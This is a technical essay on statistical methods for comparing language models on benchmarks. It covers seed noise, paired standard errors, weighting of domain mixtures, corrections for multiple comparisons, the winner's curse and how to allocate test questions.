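Developers often train small models to decide which data or design to use in a large one. A benchmark helps with that decision only if the differences between the small models' scores are large compared with the noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, expresses this as a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the largest difference in score between any two models of a given size. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

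Measuring noise across checkpoints takes little compute, because they come from a single training run. Heineman and colleagues report that this noise correlates strongly with the variation between training seeds. In their data, the signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how reliably small models predicted which of two training datasets would work better for large models.

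Changing how some maths and code benchmarks were scored also raised their signal-to-noise ratio. The new score measures how well the model predicts a correct answer written by a person, instead of marking the model's own answer right or wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0. Models with 150 million parameters then ranked in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters in 77% of cases, up from 46%.

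A high signal-to-noise ratio doesn't show that a particular gap between two models' scores is real. The noise leaves out the error that comes from the choice of questions, since every checkpoint answers the same ones. The signal depends only on the best and worst models, so one very weak model can raise it without making the others easier to tell apart.

Choosing questions by this ratio can also change the test mixture. Heineman and colleagues found that the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios had a better ratio together than all 57, and that using only those subjects reduced the error in predicting a large model's score by 32%. But this selection gives the other 41 subjects no weight, so a test that works well for choosing training data may be a poor one for a user whose questions fall mostly in those subjects.

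### Groups and domains that vary more than the average

A steady overall score can hide large changes in one part of a test. Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned their speech model on 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six seeds. The word error rates of the six versions differed by at most 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, so anyone choosing by the audiobook results would have picked the worst version for the Common Voice speakers.

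Error rates for individual groups of speakers also changed with the seed. The model made the most errors on recordings of Black speakers, and its error rate for them varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. The 95% interval for question sampling in a single run was only 1.76 points wide.

Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the model compresses audio, to compare the effect of a design choice with that of the seed. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For gaps by gender and age, compression accounted for about 90% and the seed for less than 10%. The seed had less influence when the training data grew from 460 hours to 960 hours of more varied recordings. The number of measures on which it had a larger effect than compression fell from 23 of 30 to 6.

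Repeated runs of a text model can also differ more on a single test than on the average. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training first on artificial bracket sequences helps. Three training runs of a model with 3 billion parameters had average benchmark scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on one grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. Training on brackets first raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points in all three runs, while its effect on the grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

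How much a domain's score varies between runs can also depend on the training method. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents try to improve a small language model in five domains. Across three training seeds, the final code score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with one agent's method and 6.9 with another's. A noise estimate from one method may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### How many training runs a mixture needs

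When an average gives several domains similar weights, their separate fluctuations partly cancel. A mixture concentrated on one small, unstable domain loses that protection. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two training methods at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

training runs of each method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. (The error of a gap at a given mixture also depends on question sampling.) Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 runs per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

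Those figures apply to their overall score, where logic appears to have a weight of one third. Recomputing the three Greek runs with other weights shows how much the mixture matters:

| Weight on logic | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method to detect 6.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 4.4 | 11 |
| Two thirds | 7.8 | 33 |
| All | 11.3 | 68 |

If logic had no weight, the standard deviation would be only about 1.2 points, so the same three models look stable or very unstable depending on the test mixture.

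The required number of runs is uncertain because three runs give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. The 95% interval for the Greek model's standard deviation extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the required number could be anything from 3 to about 400, rather than 11. Ginjala and colleagues had six runs and still describe their estimates of the required number as accurate only to an order of magnitude. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates would take five seeds for ethnicity and 94 for accent, and they consider 94 more than anyone will run.

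## When a small gap supports a conclusion

Model A leads Model B by 3.8 points on the original test. B leads by 0.4 points when code and law dominate, and by 1.3 at the company's target mixture. An evaluator needs the standard error of the gap at each mixture to judge which of these leads would probably hold on another set of questions.

### The error of a weighted gap

Suppose both models answer the same questions. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on every question, and the average of these differences within domain $k$ is the domain gap. If the differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$ and the domain has $n_k$ questions, the domain gap has a variance of $\sigma_k^2/n_k$. Multiplying the gap by its weight multiplies its variance by the weight squared. Each domain has its own questions, so the sampling errors are independent and the variances add up:

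$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat G(w)\big) = \sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,\sigma_k^2}{n_k} + \frac{\tau^2}{R}$$

The last term is needed only when comparing training methods. $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the overall gap when researchers repeat the training but keep the same questions, and $R$ is the number of runs of each method. $\sigma_k$ already includes randomness in the models' answers, so a separate term would count it twice.

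Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why the differences should come from the same questions. The variance of a paired difference is

$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is usually positive, so pairing reduces the error without extra testing. For right-or-wrong answers, $\sigma^2$ equals the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, minus the square of the gap. When the gap is small, a standard deviation of 0.5 per question means that exactly one model is right on about a quarter of the questions.

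That value is realistic but slightly cautious. Wang found that the paired variance is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's accuracy. Since $p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.25, this rule gives a $\sigma$ of at most 0.5. For A's three domain scores, it gives a $\sigma$ between 0.38 and 0.48.

### The worked test

With a standard deviation of 0.5, or 50 points, the variance of the maths gap is 2,500/600, or 4.2. For code and for law, it is 2,500/200, or 12.5. At the question-weighted mixture, the variance of the overall gap is 0.36 × 4.2 + 0.04 × 12.5 + 0.04 × 12.5 = 2.5, so the standard error is √2.5, or 1.6 points.

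| Test mixture (maths / code / law) | A's lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-weighted (60 / 20 / 20) | +3.8 | 1.6 | +0.7 to +6.9 |
| Equal domains | +1.0 | 1.8 | −2.5 to +4.5 |
| Mostly code and law (20 / 40 / 40) | −0.4 | 2.0 | −4.4 to +3.6 |
| Company's target mixture (15 / 55 / 30) | −1.3 | 2.2 | −5.7 to +3.1 |

Only the question-weighted lead has an interval that excludes zero. The error grows down the table because the weight moves from the domain with 600 questions to the two with 200 each. Ignoring the pairing would raise the question-weighted error to 1.9 points, and its interval would then include zero.

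So the reversal is unresolved: nobody can tell from this test which model is better when code and law dominate. But the lead clearly depends on the mixture. Moving from question weighting to 20/40/40 changes the gap by 4.2 points, and the error of a change between mixtures $w$ and $v$ comes from the differences between their weights:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat G(w)-\hat G(v)\big) = \sum_k \frac{(w_k-v_k)^2\,\sigma_k^2}{n_k}$$

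This gives the difference between the two gaps a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval from 1.7 to 6.7. Combining the gaps' own standard errors, 1.6 and 2.0, as if they were independent would give 2.6, twice the correct value. The two gaps come from the same answers, so much of their error is shared and cancels in the subtraction.

Now suppose that A and B are two training methods, with one run of each. Suppose also that repeating the training shifts the gap by the same amount in every domain, and that this shift has a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors in the first three rows rise to 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3 points. The interval for the question-weighted lead becomes 0.1 to 7.5, which barely excludes zero. If each method's own score had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation of the gap would be 1.4 points, and the interval would include zero.

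The change of 4.2 points still has an error of 1.3, because a shift that is equal in every domain moves the gap by the same amount at every mixture and cancels in the difference. This would not hold for a model like the one trained to reason in Greek, whose logic score varied by 20 points between seeds while its other scores hardly changed. If each domain's gap had its own independent deviation of 4 points, the error of the change would rise to 2.3, and even whether the gap depends on the mixture would be uncertain.

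All these standard errors were calculated as if the questions within a domain were independent, which can make them much too small. Miller calculated the standard error of one model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 0.44 points when he treated every question as independent and 1.34 when he treated each passage as a unit. A mixture-weighted score needs the same correction within each domain.

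### Unresolved does not mean equal

The interval at the 20/40/40 mixture includes a 3-point lead for either model, so it is not evidence that they are equal. To claim that they are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose a margin and, in the usual test, show that the whole 90% interval for the gap falls inside it. Here the 90% interval runs from −3.8 to +3.0, which is too wide for a margin of 2 points. If the observed gap stayed at −0.4, an evaluator would need about 4,400 questions in the same proportions to support the claim.

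Medical researchers make a similar mistake when interpreting a treatment effect that is significant in one group of patients but not in another. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns that a non-significant result in a subset doesn't establish equivalence, and that significance in only one subset doesn't show that the effects differ. It recommends testing the difference between the effects directly, as the test of the 4.2-point change does for two mixtures.

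Miller compares two invented models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", on three benchmarks. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a maths test (standard error 0.7), but trails by 3.1 on a coding test (2.1) and by 2.7 on a multilingual maths test (1.7). Dreadnought wins two of the three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead in maths is clearly different from zero. With equal weights on the benchmarks, Dreadnought leads by 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.9, so the overall winner is uncertain too.

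### Why ten mixtures are not ten confirmations

A lead for A at ten different mixtures is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all ten gaps are weighted averages of the same three domain gaps. If the code questions happened to favor A, its lead is larger at every mixture that includes code. In the example, the errors at equal domain weights and at 20/40/40 have a correlation of 0.98, so checking both is hardly better than checking one.

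If A leads at two mixtures, it must also lead at every blend of the two, because the gap is linear in the weights. Agreement at those blends therefore adds no evidence.

The opposite problem arises when an evaluator tries many mixtures and reports the most favourable one. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on visibility in AI-generated answers, says the set of allowed weights must be justified before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, an evaluator could choose weights that give a favourable ranking. An evaluator who chose one mixture in advance can use the ordinary limit of 1.96 standard errors, but one who compares several needs a higher limit. There are three common ways to set it.

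The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. A gap must then exceed 2.39 standard errors for three mixtures and 2.81 for ten. This is stricter than necessary when the gaps are highly correlated, because it allows for more separate chances of error than there are.

A second method accounts for the correlation. The evaluator resamples the questions within each domain many times, keeping both models' answers to a question together, and recomputes the gap at every mixture. For each resample, the evaluator records the largest deviation from the original gap at any mixture, in standard errors, and then replaces 1.96 with the 95th percentile of these maximums. The resulting limits are called sup-t bands. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) notes that they are narrower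 than Bonferroni's in large samples. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses the same kind of maximum for rankings, because a model's rank depends on all its gaps with other models.

The third way, Scheffé's method, covers every possible mixture. If $s_k$ is the standard error of the gap in domain $k$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac{\big(\hat G(w)-G(w)\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2} \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{(\hat g_k-g_k)^2}{s_k^2}$$

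The right-hand side doesn't depend on the weights. If the domain errors are normal, it follows a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. With three domains, its 95th percentile is 7.81, whose square root is 2.80. So once an evaluator has tried ten mixtures of three domains, the threshold that allows for all mixtures is no higher than Bonferroni's threshold for ten.

A's question-weighted lead of 3.8 points is 2.40 standard errors. That is enough for a single planned comparison, barely enough for one of three, and too little if someone found the lead by searching through all mixtures. A's 8-point lead in maths alone is 3.9 standard errors, which is enough in every case. B's lead is largest relative to its standard error at 80% code and 20% law, but there it is 3.4 points, or only 1.2 standard errors, so no mixture of these domains shows that B is better. The 4.2-point change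 is 3.25 standard errors, which is above the limit of 2.45 for a search over all pairs of mixtures.

With the 57 subjects of MMLU, Scheffé's limit would be 8.7 standard errors, and few leads between closely matched models could be that large. An evaluator with that many subjects is better off committing to a few mixtures in advance.

Clinical statisticians use the Gail–Simon test to check for a reversal, where one of two treatments is better for some patients and the other is better for the rest. They call this a qualitative interaction. *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* describes the test for a treatment that might help one sex and harm the other. When the test is applied to models, the null hypothesis is that all the domain gaps have the same sign. The evaluator divides each gap by its standard error, squares the results, and adds them up separately for the domains each model leads.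 The smaller total is the test statistic.

For B's two domains, code and law, the total is 1.4. The limit for three domains is 4.2, so the test doesn't establish that any mixture favours B. The test is conservative, and *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* notes that such tests often have little power to detect real reversals. SAS implements the test in *The FREQ Procedure*, but uses differences between proportions in separate groups of patients. An evaluator whose models answered the same questions should put the paired standard errors into the formula instead.

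### Comparing many models

Comparing more models also creates more chances of a false result. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. With no correction, at least one of the six pairs of models appeared to differ in 19% of 2,000 simulated tests. The rate would have been about 26% if the six comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because each model appears in three of them. Bonferroni's correction lowered the rate from 19% to 4%.

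He then compared six open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, where they scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the usual 5% level, but only three did after correction for multiple comparisons. One of those three was no longer significant under a second reasonable analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the corrected cutoff of 0.0033.

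*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software library for such tests, uses a published table of nine models' MMLU scores as its example. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs, not just the eight neighbours, because a ranking implies a claim about every pair. He used Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's correction and can find more differences. Only total scores were public, so he couldn't pair the models' answers to each question. A paired test might well have shown some of the three gaps to be significant.

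Models and mixtures multiply. Ten models compared at three mixtures give 135 gaps, and Bonferroni's limit for 135 comparisons is about 3.6 standard errors.

### Was the test large enough?

A significant gap can still come from a test that would often miss a gap of that size. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compares the number of questions on a test with the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the observed gap at the 5% level:

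$$N^* = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad q = \frac{N}{N^*}$$

Here $\delta$ is the observed gap and $N$ is the actual number of questions. A gap smaller than 2.8 standard errors has a $q$ below 1 and falls short of the target. (The match with Scheffé's limit for three domains is a coincidence.) A's question-weighted lead has a $q$ of 0.74, so the test would need about 1,360 questions instead of 1,000 to reach the target. For B's lead of 0.4 points at 20/40/40, it would need about 200,000.

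Kotawala applied this to 40 comparisons from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, covering all pairs of five models on four tests. Eleven comparisons fell short of the target. These were all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. None of the 23 with larger gaps fell short. He also examined the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro.

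| Requirement | Leaderboard comparisons short of the target (of 40) | MMLU-Pro neighbours short of the target (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| One planned comparison | 11 | 4 |
| Correction for the number of comparisons | 14 | 4 |
| Validity under repeated checking as the test grows | 14 | 5 |
| Subjects treated as clusters | not calculated | 6 |

A low $q$ does not mean that two models are equal, and it doesn't overturn a significant result. On HellaSwag, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 but a $q$ of about one half. An exact version of the same test gave a p-value of 0.054. Because $q$ is the squared number of standard errors on another scale, it adds no evidence about a single pair of models. Benchmark designers can use it to work out how much larger the test would have to be.

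In the 40 leaderboard comparisons, the formula for paired answers typically required less than half as many questions as the one for separate groups. Kotawala also warns that researchers who multiply a standard sample-size calculator's result for separate groups by one minus the correlation will get only half the required number when the scores are close.

The last row of the table concerns a different population of questions. The models ranked fourth and fifth on MMLU-Pro were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters, the number rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains, because the gap came mainly from particular subjects. Clustering by subject tests whether the lead would hold on a test with other subjects. An evaluator who has fixed the weight of each subject only needs to compare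 the models on those subjects, and the benchmark has enough questions to establish the lead there.

### A range of ranks for each model

Paired tests can also show how precisely a benchmark determines each model's rank. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tests each model against every other one on a subject and applies Holm's correction. If two of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, its rank interval is 3 to 6. In the paper's simulations, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time even when some models were exactly tied, compared with 66% for intervals from the ordinary bootstrap.

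They applied the method to the PromptEval data on 15 models, the same data that Hait reweighted. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the method could not distinguish any of the models from the others, so any ranking of them on that subject could be due to chance.

They then combined the intervals for single subjects into a predicted range for each model's rank on a new subject. The range runs from a low percentile of the subjects' lower bounds to a high percentile of their upper bounds. With the settings they used for MMLU, the prediction is only guaranteed to be right at least 45% of the time. The predictions also count every subject equally, so they don't show which model scores better on a stated mixture.

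*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows that the same average gaps have different errors depending on what counts as one observation. The 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt templates give 570,000 combinations for each model. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated each combination as independent, all 15 models were clearly separated. When they averaged within subjects and used the 57 subjects as observations, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

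The first analysis understates the error because it counts the same question 100 times. The second accounts for variation from selecting new subjects, which is unnecessary when the mixture is fixed. If the mixture and prompts are both fixed, an evaluator can average each question's scores across prompts and then apply the weighted formula, with questions as the observations.

Their paper also uses an indifference margin, below which a gap is too small to matter. With a margin of 2 points, a model counts as better only if the test shows that its lead exceeds 2 points. A's question-weighted lead would not meet this standard, because its interval extends down to 0.7 points.

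### The winner's curse

The highest score on a leaderboard is usually an overestimate of the model's ability. A model reaches first place partly through ability and partly through luck with the questions, so choosing the highest score favours lucky models. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It affects private tests too, because it can happen even if nobody has seen the questions in advance.

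Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate its size by resampling. On SWE-bench Verified, which then had 173 models and 500 tasks, their method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
2. Take the top model in this draw and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
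4. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{268/500}$, because smaller samples exaggerate the effect.

They draw fewer than 500 tasks because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are tied or nearly tied, as Neuhof and Benjamini also found.

The two leading entries both scored 79.2%, and the correction lowers them to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. In the resamples, the two leaders each finished first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed entry did so 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the leading tier, meaning that the models' ranges of plausible ranks share at least one rank.

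Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It was largest on a 50-task instruction-following test, where 19 of 81 models shared the leading tier. Halving the winner's curse requires about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. On average, the winner's score was 2.38 points too high before correction and 0.73 points too high after. These errors are larger than on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks. The correction doesn't account for run-to-run changes in the models' answers, and it can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the sampling error.

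A search over mixtures has the same effect. If a developer reports the mixture at which its model's lead is largest relative to the error, the published lead will tend to be too large, because the choice of weights depends partly on luck in each domain. Choosing the mixture on half of the questions and measuring the lead on the other half removes this bias, but each half gives a less precise result than the whole test.

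### One rule for agent leaderboards

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) counts an agent as better at the target mixture if the interval for the gap excludes zero and the observed gap is at least 2 points. This rule is easier to meet than Neuhof and Benjamini's, which requires the whole interval to exceed the margin. A's question-weighted lead of 3.8 points passes Huang's rule.

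The rule gives each comparison the first of these labels that applies:

- **Unsupported:** the target gives weight to a domain in which one of the agents has no results.
- **Verifier-sensitive:** expert graders and an automatic grader choose different winners.
- **Underpowered:** the interval includes zero, or the gap is below 2 points.
- **Target-sensitive:** the target mixture reverses the published order, or the gap changes by more than 2 points even after allowing for uncertainty.
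- **Stable:** none of the above.

Huang tested the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, giving equal weight to each of its 12 software projects. Of the 45 pairs, 5 were stable, 1 was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. When he widened the intervals to allow for all 45 comparisons at once, they all included zero. Equal weights moved the estimated gap by at least 2 points in 31 pairs, so the mixture seemed to matter a great deal, but the test was too small to establish which entry in each pair was ahead. This must be partly because equal weights give the smallest projects far more influence than their few tasks can support.

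A simulation by Huang shows why the rule accounts for uncertainty before labelling a pair target-sensitive. One of the two simulated agents was better in every domain. A simpler rule, based only on how far the estimated gap moved, wrongly labelled the pair target-sensitive in 47 of 300 runs. Huang's full rule correctly labelled it stable in 99.7% of runs.

A and B get the label "underpowered" at the 20/40/40 mixture. More questions might not reveal a winner, because the true gap may be smaller than the 2-point margin. The 4.2-point change does not by itself count as target-sensitive, because its interval extends down to 1.7, just below the margin. With a 1-point margin, the evaluator would record that the mixture matters and that the winner at 20/40/40 is unknown.

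Huang also reports the size of the smallest reweighting that erases a lead, which he calls the sign-flip radius. It counts both the weight removed from some domains and the weight added to others, so it is twice the amount of weight moved. Erasing A's question-weighted lead requires moving about 32 percentage points of weight, which gives a radius of 0.63.

The radius is uncertain too, because it depends on estimated domain gaps. B's 4-point lead in code has a standard error of 3.5. Moving 20 points of weight would be enough to erase A's overall lead if B's true lead in code were one standard error larger, but the evaluator would have to move 50 points if B's lead were one standard error smaller.

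## Designing and reporting a mixture-weighted evaluation

The test of models A and B couldn't show which is better for the company, partly because 600 of its 1,000 questions were about maths, which makes up only 15% of the company's requests. An evaluator who chooses the mixtures before collecting answers can include more questions from the domains that need them.

### Choosing the domains

A domain is worth separating if its share could plausibly differ between users and the gap between the models is different there than in the other domains. If model A trails model B by the same amount in contract law and tax law, splitting law into those two can't affect the comparison. Results from older models can suggest which splits matter. Using results from the models being compared would let luck on particular questions influence which domains are separated.

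Evaluators often make the mistake of adopting the categories in a benchmark's files. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, instead started from the work of German public offices and tested 39 models on summarising documents, answering questions and extracting topics. Offices do these tasks in different proportions, and the best model differed between tasks, so the weights can change which model suits an office best. Dalerci and colleagues also measured energy use. Because it has no common unit with answer quality, they plotted quality against energy use and marked the models that no other model beat on both. Gemma2 9B, for example, had the fifth-highest quality and the third-lowest energy use. With such a plot, an office can decide for itself how to weigh quality against energy use.

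The opposite error is to split domains so finely that each has too few questions to compare models precisely. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 50 points per question, the average difference in a domain with 25 questions has a standard error of 10 points.

### Fixing the mixtures in advance

Five kinds of mixture cover most purposes:

- **Question-weighted:** this allows comparison with published scores.
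- **Equal domains:** this removes the influence of domain size.
- **One or more target mixtures:** these match the intended uses, and the evaluator names one of them as the primary comparison.
- **Each domain alone:** readers can compute any other mixture from these scores.
- **A capped worst case:** the evaluator fixes the cap in advance, and the results then determine the weights.

The cap on how far each domain's share can move has to suit the starting mixture. Letting each share double restricts the mixture when code is 20% of the test, but the company's code share is 55%, so doubling would allow a test of only code. A limit of 10 percentage points either way is more informative. When shares stay within that limit of the company's target mixture, B's estimated lead ranges from 0.1 to 2.5 points.

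Evaluators often publish scores without stating the weights. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, note that the choice between question-weighted and equal-subject averages changes MMLU results by several points and often goes unreported. The prompt format also has to stay the same across mixtures, because otherwise nobody could separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompts. On a set of school science questions, they found that switching between two common formats raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%.

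### One set of answers for every mixture

Once the model has answered the questions, the evaluator should reweight those answers for each mixture instead of assembling a new set of questions. New sets add question sampling error that is unrelated to the weights.

If an evaluator builds two separate tests of 500 questions, one with the original 60/20/20 proportions and one with 20/40/40, A's lead on each test has a standard error of 2.2 points. The change in its lead between the two tests then has a standard error of 3.2 points. Reweighting the same 1,000 answers reduces that to 1.3 points. The 4.2-point change in A's lead is more than three standard errors with reweighting but only 1.3 standard errors with separate tests, where it would look like chance.

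New questions are still necessary if a domain has too few, or if the existing ones don't resemble what users ask.

### Dividing the questions among the domains

For one target mixture and a fixed number of questions, the best number for domain $k$ is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of the paired differences there:

$$n_k \propto w_k\,\sigma_k$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give a simple way to derive it. If a domain already has $n_k$ questions, one more lowers the variance of the overall score by

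$$\frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{n_k(n_k+1)}$$

Giving each new question to the domain where it reduces the variance most produces the best allocation at every test size. The reductions are nearly equal when $w_k\sigma_k/n_k$ is the same in every domain, which is Neyman's rule. If a question in domain $k$ costs $c_k$ to write and grade, $n_k$ should instead be proportional to $w_k\sigma_k/\sqrt{c_k}$. With equal standard deviations and costs, the company would put 30% of its questions in law. If law questions cost four times as much as the others because lawyers had to grade them, law's share would fall to about 18%.

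The table gives the standard error of A's lead for four ways of dividing 1,000 questions, with a standard deviation of 50 points in every domain.

| Questions (maths / code / law) | Question-weighted | Equal domains | Mostly code and law | Company's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 200 / 200 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.04 | 2.24 |
| A third each | 1.82 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| 150 / 550 / 300 | 2.55 | 1.81 | 1.65 | 1.58 |
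| 387 / 355 / 258 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.77 |

Changing the original division of questions to equal thirds cuts the error at equal domain weights from 1.8 to 1.6 points. A division that matches the company's target cuts the error at that target from 2.2 to 1.6 points, which would otherwise take twice as many questions. But that division has the largest error of the four for the question-weighted average.

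The last row is a compromise that takes the largest share each domain has in any of the four mixtures (60%, 55% and 40%) and scales these down to add up to 100%. Hait proves that this rule minimises the largest factor by which any answer has to be weighted up. A numerical search for the smallest maximum error reduces it only slightly, from 1.77 points to 1.75. Equal thirds are nearly as good, at 1.82, and are the best choice if the evaluator also wants the least certain single-domain gap to be as precise as possible.

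Allocating questions in proportion to the domain weights matters more than knowing the standard deviations precisely. For the two models Hait compared on MMLU, the standard deviation of the paired difference ranged from 24 to 64 points across subjects, with a median of 40. If three equally weighted domains had those three values, Neyman allocation would need only 13% fewer questions than an equal split for the same precision.

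A small pilot can lead to a poor allocation of questions. If exactly one of two models is right on a quarter of the questions in a domain, a pilot of five questions has a 24% chance of finding no disagreement. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a rule that relies on this estimate gives the domain no more questions. In simulations by Morikawa and colleagues, rules of this kind sometimes produced more than ten times the variance of the ideal allocation. Their own method repeatedly draws plausible standard deviations, accounting for the uncertainty left by the pilot, and uses them to choose which domain to sample next. On a collection of online comments, it lowered squared error by 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation. Evaluators who don't want to run such a method can assume that all domains have the same standard deviation and allocate questions in proportion to their weights.

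In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a smaller model instead of a pilot. The smaller model answers every question ten times, and they group the questions by how much its answers vary in meaning. Groups with less consistent answers then get more of the expensive grading. With 70 graded answers, the method reduced squared error by up to 28% compared with random selection, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer graded answers for the same precision. The allocation stays fairly close to proportional because they add a constant to the estimated standard deviations that is larger than the estimates. As a result, no group's questions are graded at more than 1.67 times the rate of another's.

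The same formula can set how many times to ask each question. *Position* (2025) proposes asking each question a few times, estimating how much the results vary, and using the remaining queries on the questions whose results vary most. This reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers but not the error from sampling questions, and a short first round can misestimate the variation, just as a small pilot can.

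### Testing that may stop early

When grading is expensive, an evaluator may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once one model is clearly ahead. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this. Hait simulated two equally good models, computed a 95% interval after each batch and stopped if the interval put the first model ahead. This wrongly declared the first model better in 16.4% of 10,000 simulations, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single planned check. An evaluator who checks repeatedly needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true gap with 95% probability, however many checks are made.

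One of the two main ways to build a confidence sequence for a mixture is a pooled design. The evaluator draws a domain with the probabilities in the target mixture, draws a question from that domain, and records the difference between the two models' scores. The average difference directly estimates the gap between the models on the target mixture, so a single confidence sequence is enough.

In the stratified design that Hait compares with it, every domain has its own sequence, and the interval for the mixture is the weighted sum of the domain intervals. This interval is wide because it allows for every domain being at its worst limit at once, whereas independent errors partly cancel in an ordinary weighted average. With $K$ similar domains, it is at least $\sqrt{K}$ times as wide as the pooled interval, so the test needs at least $K$ times as many questions to reach the same width. Each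 domain's sequence must also meet a stricter error limit so that all of them hold together.

Hait replayed both designs on the MMLU answers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B, treating the 57 subjects as domains. The figures are the median number of questions the test needed to show that Llama was ahead, with each question given to both models.

| Target mixture | Stratified, best allocation | Pooled |
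|---|---|---|
| Equal subjects | 30,385 | 305 |
| Question-weighted | 23,985 | 305 |
| Double weight on science | 27,585 | 305 |

Changing the allocation within the stratified design saved at most 27.5%. Neyman allocation, the best rule for a test of fixed size, saved under 2% on the question-weighted target, because minimising a sum of widths requires a different rule, $n_k \propto (w_k\sigma_k)^{2/3}$. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a similar conflict in tests that decide whether to accept a new version of a model, where Neyman allocation can assign few labels to the prompts that most limit how fast evidence builds up.

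The stratified design needs more questions, but its intervals hold for every subject, so the evaluator can choose a new mixture after seeing the data. A compromise is to name several target mixtures in advance and update one sequence for each from the same stream of questions. With three targets, this took a median of 445 questions to establish the sign of all three gaps, and it gave an interval for each.

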